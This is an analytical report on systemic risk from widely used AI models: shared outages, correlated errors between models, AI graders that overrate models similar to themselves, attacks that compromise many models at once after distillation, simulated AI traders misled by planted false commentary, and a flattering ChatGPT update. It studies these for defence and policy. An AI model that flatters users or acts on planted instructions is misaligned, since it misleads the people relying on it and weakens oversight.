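The times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

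Each company gave a different explanation. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed, without saying why, and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed the routing error. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and Cloudflare said its network was working normally.

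The most plausible link is between Grok and Claude. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis, and the two outages began within minutes of each other. But SpaceXAI didn't name the affected partners, and Anthropic didn't say whether its problem came from Memphis. Anthropic also uses several other suppliers, and Claude recovered about 45 minutes before Grok. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running on other machines, so a shared fault would have been in something both relied on, such as the power supply or the network.

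ChatGPT's outage began more than an hour later. Some people on the social network X suggested that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make this a cascade like those on power grids. This is conjecture, and OpenAI did not mention extra traffic. Judging by web visits in September, ChatGPT's traffic would have risen by roughly 20% if all Claude and Grok users had switched to it at once. That could overload a service with little spare capacity, especially as some tasks need far more computing than others.

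Coincidence is another possibility, and its likelihood depends on when outages happen. Suppose each company has 50 outages a year, each lasting three hours, at independent random times. All three overlap whenever one company's outage starts while the other two are already down:

Triple overlaps per year ≈ 3 × 50³ × (3 ÷ 8,760)² ≈ 0.04

That is about once in 23 years. But heavy traffic and engineers' changes both tend to come during working hours. If all the outages fell within the same 2,000 working hours a year, the figure would rise to about 0.84 a year, or once every 14 months. Three outages on a Thursday morning are therefore weak evidence of a shared fault.

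Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot judge how likely such an event is to recur without clear explanations from the providers. A company that bought from both Anthropic and SpaceXAI might have depended on one site in Memphis without knowing it.

### Did better safety allow this growth?

Developers and governments do hold back models they consider unsafe. When Anthropic first presented Mythos, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly, according to Kahn. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 when the US government asked it to limit access. Google gave its two Gemini 4 models first to partners and people who defend computer systems, as Momentic notes.

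Whether a company holds a model back also depends on which tests the model must pass before launch. Before the flattering update, OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. It later promised to block launches over bad behaviour, including deception, so its requirements are now stricter, at least on paper.

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a safety measure widening a model's use. Anthropic had limited the underlying model to a few organisations and offered it to the public only after adding safeguards. The government withdrew Fable 5 when it lost confidence in those safeguards, then allowed it back after Anthropic made new commitments. The case resembles the relaxed rules for twin-engine aircraft, but aviation regulators had years of data on engine shutdowns, while the government relied mostly on Anthropic's promises.

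These decisions explain why a model's reach may stay small, but once it is available, its use depends on other factors, such as capability and price. In October, Ramp's customers spent 69.5% of their AI budgets on the most powerful models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average price they paid per token fell by 21% in a single month. Demand for GPT-5.6 already existed when its restriction ended. The model was still limited to vetted partners at the end of June, but by mid-August its Sol version accounted for a quarter of the tokens Ramp's customers bought.

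There are so few suppliers largely because training is expensive. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the 2025 safety report. That cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model afterwards. A developer that spends $500 million on training must recover $50 from each of 10 million users, but only 50 cents from each of a billion. These economies of scale, like those of container ships, would favour a few large developers even if safety never improved.

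Surveys of business customers give mixed evidence. In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted in Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for switching models, 44% gave price and 42% gave performance. The differences are small, and "security" may mean protecting company data rather than getting reliable answers. In 2025, Menlo reported that companies chose suppliers based on performance (BigDATAwire, 2025).

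Customers' behaviour is stronger evidence, and in two cases a well-publicised failure did not drive many of them away. ChatGPT's share of web visits was 76.5% in February 2025 and 79.0% in May, just after an update that made it flatter users. Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose in the month after Fable 5 came back. As with the 747, growth seems to require a minimum level of safety, while capability, cost and convenience determine how much growth there is.

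### The four questions for AI models

Models have probably become less likely to fail at a given task. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. But people respond by giving them longer and more important tasks, much as Peltzman's drivers responded to seat belts by driving faster. A fair comparison would count harmful failures per million uses on tasks of equal difficulty. Companies publish the times of their outages, but there is no similar record of bad answers. The safety report lists the lack of incident reporting among the main obstacles to judging whether precautions work.

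The largest possible loss has grown. ChatGPT has 2.4 times as many weekly users as it had in April 2025, so a fault in its default model could reach proportionally more people. People also rely on it for more, and OpenAI noted after the flattering update that they were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of all AI use has fallen, which limits the damage to the market as a whole but doesn't reduce the number of people one fault can reach.

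Some of that growth depended on safety, since developers and the US government held back models they considered unsafe, but safety was probably not the main cause.

Nobody yet knows whether expected loss has fallen. For harms that add up (a = 1), the total is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If use had grown only as fast as ChatGPT's weekly users since April 2025, the average harm per use would have had to fall by more than 58% for the total to fall. Harm from outages is easy to count, because a three-hour outage sets back each user's work by at most three hours. Bad advice is much harder to count, and users' complaints are an unreliable guide to it, since the people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release mostly liked it.

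## Whether different AI models fail together

A company that pays for two AI models can switch to the other when one goes down, unless both depend on the same data centre. Wrong answers are harder to guard against, because a second model is a useful check only if it is usually right where the first is wrong. Errors are correlated when different systems make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. If models from competing companies have correlated errors, the same mistake can reach more people than any single company serves.

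### Why models may share errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can all have the same gaps. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a simple version of this problem. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 has an unusual but reliable source of income, and a lender trains a model on 1,000 past borrowers. There is a 37% chance that the data include no such borrower, in which case the model may reject every applicant with that kind of income. If five lenders train on the same data, the chance that all five models have this gap is still 37%, compared with 0.7% if each lender trains on its own 1,000 borrowers.

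Retraining on the same 1,000 borrowers cannot supply the missing information, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help. But some errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values, so models trained separately on the same data can fail on different cases.

Similar training methods are a second likely cause. Most developers use the same basic design, the transformer, and then train the model to give answers that people rate highly. The flattery in OpenAI's update came partly from users' thumbs-up ratings, and another company that relied on similar ratings could have produced a similar fault.

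Models also learn from one another through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek improved versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama by training them on answers from its own R1 model. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, add that outside programmers have trained models from five developers on answers attributed to Anthropic's Claude. They also cite research showing that distillation can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. Nobody yet knows how much each of the three causes contributes.

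### How often models make the same mistake

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
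| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and rated some of the matches themselves for comparison. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. People would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, so some of the models' excess agreement comes from the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. For a typical question in this set, about 60% of the models chose the same wrong answer, compared with about 23% expected by chance. On one question all 37 chose the same answer, and when that happens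 the answer key may be wrong.

Why two models give the same wrong answers is less clear. On the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic design. It was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. On HELM, which includes more of the leading commercial models, accuracy mattered much more, adding about 13 points, compared with 2 for sharing a company.

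Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 19, so their similarity is about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Part of the trend may arise because the questions that good models still get wrong are the hardest and most misleading.

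Forecasts avoid the problem of faulty answer keys. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left it almost unchanged. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. (The usual formula gives 1.2.)

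That correlation overstates how alike the models are, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two people guess independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with people is valid only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

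All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of shared error. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an error of 11 points. Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases after ChatGPT appeared and found no sign of it, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The models are also much less capable than today's.

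### When one model checks another

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers and watch for bad behaviour. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

Goel and colleagues tested nine graders on 39 models and found that graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because models similar to a good grader also tend to be good. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

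Using a checker from another company seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

Chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

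Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2%, but halving each checker's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%.

The measured results were similar. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Using two models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker therefore seems to help more than one from a different family. Adding checkers also has limits. In a study they cite, nine leading models used as graders gave only about as much information as two independent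 ones.

The formula also shows that models' errors can become more correlated while shared mistakes become rarer. If two models each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong on 7.2% of questions. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation rises to 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. But the chance that the second model is also wrong when the first is wrong rises from 36% to 62%, so comparing their answers catches a smaller share of the first model's mistakes.

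### AI traders in a simulated market

Financial markets are a natural place to look for shared errors because many traders act on the same news at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, varying the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model traded on the gap, then compared the part of each model's trading that the gap didn't explain across all 21 pairs of models.

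Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftover behaviour. Scores on a general knowledge test, together with whether the two models shared a provider, explained 58% of the differences between pairs. Sharing a provider had no detectable effect by itself. One model's leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, about half. In the variance formula near the start, ρ was about 0.48, so averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

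This evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift six results, and the usual significance tests don't account for this. At most about three pairs share a provider, too few to show that providers don't matter. Most of the models were small, cheap versions. The leftover behaviour also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views, so some of the similarity may come from good judgement.

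Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, one AI model controlled some of the traders and the rest bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

False commentary reversed this. In every round, all the AI traders read eight comments saying the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders in the market were AI models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as when all the traders were random. One model traded in the right direction just 42% of the time, whereas the same models always did so when the commentary was mixed and neutral.

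Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the simulation shows what happens when every trader reads the same false news, but not whether models from different companies would all believe it. The false news didn't affect the random traders because they read nothing. Human traders who read the same eight comments would be a fairer comparison, and some of them would presumably have sold too. Each condition was also run only three times. Still, the simulation shows that the same group of traders can make a market safer on ordinary days and more dangerous when their shared information is wrong.

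### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can look for shared weaknesses deliberately. Developers usually test how easily someone can get one model to produce harmful answers, or whether an attack on one model also works on another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure for a whole group:

Robustness of a group = smallest number of different attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the models ÷ number of models

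A group of eight models has a robustness of 1/8 if one attack works on all of them, and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Two groups of equally strong models can therefore differ greatly in how much work it takes to compromise all the models in the group.

The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in a group, before and after the models were trained on another model's answers.

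| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number of attacks needed fell by 47% for the six models and 29% for the eight. Individual models also became easier to attack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In a third group, of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the group fell by 15% while average individual robustness fell by only 5%, so testing one model at a time would have missed most of the change.

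The figures are estimates from a search, so the true numbers of attacks may be lower. The comparison is also between the same models before and after training, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from having a common teacher and how much from any extra training of this kind. Testing groups whose members each learned from a different model would separate the two effects.

### How a better shared algorithm can make everyone worse off

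Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on one algorithm. The usual worry, as with Windows computers, is that a rare shock will disable every copy at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without such a shock, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, who would be worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the remaining applicant it ranks highest. Each firm's manager ranks the applicants correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise, and the two managers' mistakes are independent. A vendor offers an algorithm that is right 88% of the time but gives every customer the same ranking. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

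| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.01 | 5.40 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it and get 5.40 each, instead of the 5.48 they would have had with their managers. The shared algorithm leaves the best applicant without a job 12% of the time. With two managers, this happens only when both are wrong, which is 4% of the time. If the algorithm were right more than about 90% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it.

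Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second. And the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. One standard model of ranking always meets both conditions, but in another, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

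The losses are often small. In one of their examples, with three firms and four applicants, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%, though they can also construct much worse cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

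Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different AI models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the same quarter of applicants would get all the interviews and the other 75% would get none.

When each firm could hire one person, however, the firms hired the best people if they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Among the arrangements that used AI, the firms did worst when they all used the same model. But the applicants who found jobs did best under that arrangement, because the top-ranked ones could choose from many offers.

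### The case for a single algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later concluded that the critics had overstated the danger.

The best-known objection to a single algorithm is that it can shut someone out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. They would give less weight to the interview figures above, because an interview that does not lead to a job is usually worth little. A single biased algorithm could put a whole social group at the bottom of every list. But with many algorithms, people can miss out even if every firm ranks them second, because each firm hires its own first choice. Which arrangement is more likely to exclude a group depends on the biases, and bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in ninety.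 They also doubt that a single algorithm would reject the same people every year, since any decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

They also reject the objections that a single algorithm makes applicants' efforts to improve their prospects pointless and that it gives everyone one target to game. An algorithm can reward things people can change, such as education. Variety in how firms choose also favours those with the time and money to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

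The objections they accept are about information. Independent algorithms together contain more information than one shared algorithm, so their separate mistakes partly cancel out. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate ranking.

Independent algorithms also explore more. Suppose a good restaurant has a few bad nights when it opens. If everyone follows the same record of past visits, they may all stop going and never find out that it is good. If several groups keep separate records, some will probably keep going. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to misjudge which of two options is better.

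Both objections hold only if the single algorithm is no better than each of its rivals. In the hiring simulations, a single algorithm that combined all the rivals' information did better than the separate ones, and it learned who the best applicants were about as well. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building one may be impractical, because someone would have to collect everything each firm knows. They also point out that services such as Google and Netflix already experiment with less certain choices, and that firms can profit by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm misses.

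Correlated errors strengthen the case for using a single algorithm. The argument for variety assumes that different algorithms make independent mistakes, and the less true this is, the less a society loses by using only one. A market with ten AI models that share most of their errors already has much of the weakness of a monoculture.

Their defence covers the risks in hiring better than the risks from widely used AI models. They compare average results (the case a = 1 in the worked example at the start) and do not analyse a rare failure that affects everyone at once. An algorithm that combines all the rival algorithms would make fewer mistakes on ordinary days, but a fault in it would affect every firm. Their answer on exclusion also depends on a fixed number of jobs, so that one applicant's loss is another's gain. They acknowledge that film awards are different, because every jury can choose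 the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. If every doctor relied on models with the same error, every patient with a particular disease could get the same wrong diagnosis, and nobody else would benefit.

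## Ways to spread the risk from widely used AI models

A company can lose access to an AI model it uses because of an outage, a bad update or a government order, or the model can keep running and give wrong answers. No single precaution covers all of these. A second supplier helps with most outages but much less with wrong answers, because models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes.

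### How much a backup provider helps

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and a company can switch between them instantly. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.005² of the year, which is 13 minutes. Now suppose a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that stops both, such as a fault in a data centre they both rent. If u is the share of time each provider is down, and c is the share of time when the common cause stops both, then:

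Share of time both are down ≈ c + (u − c)² = 0.0005 + 0.0045² ≈ 0.00052

That is about 4.6 hours a year, or 21 times as long as with independent failures.

| Arrangement | Hours without AI in a year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 |
| Two, failing independently | 0.2 |
| Two, with a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 |
| Three, with the same tenth shared by all | 4.4 |
| Two, with a twentieth of downtime shared | 2.4 |

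Adding a third provider reduces downtime by only 11 minutes a year, while halving the downtime that two providers share reduces it by more than two hours. Finding out what the two providers have in common is therefore more useful than adding a third.

Switching to the backup model can fail, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another, or because the company may not have permission to send its customers' data to the second provider. If switching works nine times out of ten, the company is without AI for about 8.5 hours a year. Providers usually charge software developers by the amount of text processed, so an idle backup costs little in fees. Testing the company's software on both models whenever either one changes costs more.

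No single customer can ensure that its backup provider has enough capacity. Suppose three equal providers each use 75% of their computing power. If one fails and all its customers switch to the other two, each of those would need 112.5% of its capacity. To absorb the extra work, each provider would have to own 50% more computing power than it normally uses. Grid operators keep such a margin under the n-1 rule, but AI providers have no such obligation. A provider could protect its existing customers by turning away those who try to switch during an emergency, much as weak links between power grids keep a cascade from spreading, but the customers turned away would then have no backup.

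Many companies already pay several providers. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. But using different models for different tasks doesn't create a backup. A job that needs two models stops whenever either is down, about 87 hours a year. Form3, a British payments company, has a stronger arrangement for cloud computing. According to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, it runs its services on several cloud providers at once, so if one fails the others are already running.

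A backup can also lead a company to depend more on AI, as Peltzman's theory of risk compensation would predict. If the backup cuts outages from 44 hours a year to 4.6, staff get less practice at working without AI. They may forget how, or the company may not replace the people who knew. If each hour without AI then costs the company ten times as much, its yearly losses from outages will be no lower than before.

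### Finding out what suppliers have in common

In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen released a study, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. *AI Resilience* (2026), the university's announcement, warns that failures could spread across entire industries.

The researchers describe two ways AI failures could affect many companies at once. Concentration means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that separate systems make similar bad decisions because they rely on similar data, assumptions or decision logic. Customers notice a provider's outage within minutes, but *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that a correlated error may come to light only through complaints, lawsuits or insurance claims at seemingly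 unrelated companies.

Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees work for Zurich, so the study is mainly evidence of what worries people at one large insurer.

Zurich advises companies to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. A hospital might buy a transcription tool, a booking assistant and a billing checker from three vendors that all use one model in one data centre. A map would show that all three tools could fail together, which the hospital couldn't tell from its contracts. British financial firms have many dependencies to map. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight,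 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, the register also covers subcontractors. But a register depends on what suppliers disclose, and SpaceXAI did not name the partners affected by its Memphis outage.

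Contracts also can't show whether two models make the same mistakes. A company could test this by giving both models a few thousand of its own past cases and counting how often both get the same case wrong. Mapping shows where a backup would be useless, though it does not make any failure smaller by itself.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model on a company's own machines keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or stops offering it. A second American provider gives less protection against a government order, because in June 2026 the US government was restricting new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

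Those restrictions worried people in Britain. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). In October the Council for Science and Technology urged the government to develop an AI sovereignty plan (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). *Locked in*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, calls it a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will be cut off. It also says the United States has asked developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute.

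The main cost of this fallback is computing power. If a company rents eight chips at $3 an hour each and keeps them ready all year, it pays about $210,000. If it needs the backup for 44 hours, each hour of use costs almost $4,800. Twenty companies could share the machines, but if they all use the same main provider, they will all need the machines at once.

Companies that already use an open-weight model, for privacy or to save money, get the fallback at almost no extra cost, but they are a minority. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that open-weight models accounted for about 11% of companies' language model use, down from 19% a year earlier.

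An open-weight model may still share weaknesses with the model it replaces, especially if its developer trained it on that model's answers. It may also be less capable, so it suits routine work better than the hardest tasks. For some critical jobs, a paper form and a trained person are a better fallback than another model.

### Older versions and slower releases

Keeping an older version available protects against a bad update, as it did when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o. Companies that build software on a model can often choose a dated version, which stays the same until the provider retires it. Customers then move to new versions at different times, so a fault in a new version reaches only those who have moved.

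An old model is cheap to store but expensive to offer to many users. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, but running it for many users occupies chips that a newer model could use. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the parameters of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep offering those models to customers.

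An old version of a model does not help in an outage if it runs in the same data centres as the new one. It also keeps its weaknesses, including any jailbreaks attackers have learned since its release.

Staged release can catch a harmful change in a model's answers only if somebody checks for it. Suppose an update doubles the rate of dangerous advice from one conversation in 10,000 to two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, the developer would have to check about 235,000 conversations from each version. ChatGPT's users have that many within minutes, but at two minutes each, people would need almost 16,000 hours to read them all. Developers can use AI graders instead, but a grader may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. Staged release also delays updates, which matters most when the new version fixes a security flaw.

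### Limits on what a model may do

Limiting a model's powers reduces the damage from wrong answers, even if nobody notices them at first. Suppose a shop's AI handles 50,000 refund requests a day, and a faulty update makes it wrongly approve 1% of them. If the AI can refund up to $100 without a person's approval, the shop loses at most $50,000 a day. If the limit is $5,000, the shop could lose up to $2.5 million a day.

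Zurich recommends such limits. It also advises companies to test whether staff can override the AI's decisions and keep critical work going without it. These measures slow work, and a person's approval adds little protection if that person approves everything.

Limits set by each company do not cap the total loss across all of them. If 1,000 shops use the same model, the faulty update could cost them $50 million a day even though every shop stays within its $100 limit. Many stock exchanges have market-wide limits, called circuit breakers, that halt trading after sharp price moves. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2026) that authorities may need to apply circuit breakers more widely and more often as traders use more AI.

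### Why shared failures are hard to insure

Insurance spreads the cost of failures among many customers, which works well only if most of their losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The table compares independent failures with a single fault that hits all the companies at once.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
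|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in most years | $80–120 million | None |
| Claims in a very bad year | $150 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly return to investors, at 8% of the reserve | $4 million | $792 million |
| Premium per company, before expenses | $10,400 | $89,200 |

In both cases the insurer holds a reserve to cover the gap between claims in an average year and claims in a very bad one. With independent failures, claims exceed $150 million in less than one year in 100,000. With a shared fault, the insurer must always be able to pay $10 billion, and the investors who provide that money expect a return every year. A company would therefore pay about $89,200 a year to cover an average loss of $10,000, and many would rather go without insurance.

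Insurers can't easily tell whether the AI risks they cover are separate or shared, because their claims records contain many ordinary losses and hardly any that hit many customers at once. AI losses are also hard to find in those records because they fall under cyber, liability, and directors' and officers' policies. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims therefore understate what insurers could owe.

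Capital rules may not correct the problem. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared fault with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year could therefore add little to the required capital, even if it would bankrupt the insurer.

Zurich and St. Gallen sort AI risks into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrations, not theirs.

| Zone | Type of loss | Example |
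|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited and easy to understand | A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price |
| 2 | Clear cause, many companies affected | A provider's outage stops its customers' work |
| 3 | Hard to explain, unclear who is liable | A bank can't establish why its AI refused a loan |
| 4 | Cause and scale hard to determine in advance | Several models give doctors the same bad advice |

Existing insurance can in principle cover the first zone. A risk can move between zones as companies use more AI or get better at recovering from failures.

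Zurich treats insurability as a test of whether a risk is still manageable. It lists higher premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and stricter paperwork as possible early warnings. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions.

Zurich suggests that governments and insurers share the cost of the largest losses, as they do in some schemes for natural catastrophes and terrorism. This would make compensation more reliable, but it could also encourage more people to depend on the same model. Cheap public cover for AI failures would weaken one of the few financial reasons to avoid doing so, just as the US government's war-risk cover helped airlines keep flying the first 747s.

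### Supervising the suppliers

Britain and the European Union both let regulators oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. In Britain, the Treasury chooses these companies and calls them critical third parties. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

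Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the British list, and Google appears only through its cloud business. The regulators oversee only specific services that are important to the whole financial system, so they could examine an AI model sold through Google's or Microsoft's cloud only if it formed part of one of those services. Financial firms remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

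The supervision also costs money. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost.

The EU published its first list of critical suppliers under DORA in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. The law covers digital and data services in general, and the list also included Bloomberg and the consulting firm Accenture. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore describe DORA too narrowly when they write that it covers critical suppliers only for cloud computing. Regulators could probably add an AI developer if enough financial firms came to depend on it.

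Cecchetti and colleagues' stronger objection is that DORA aims to keep suppliers running but does not address the risks they create for the financial system. A model could run without interruption all year and still lead a hundred banks to make the same bad loans.

DORA requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. This is close to a legal requirement for a backup, although a plan to switch suppliers over several months would not help during a three-hour outage.

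Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission considers how widely companies use a model when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk". It presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to reduce the number of people who depend on the model.

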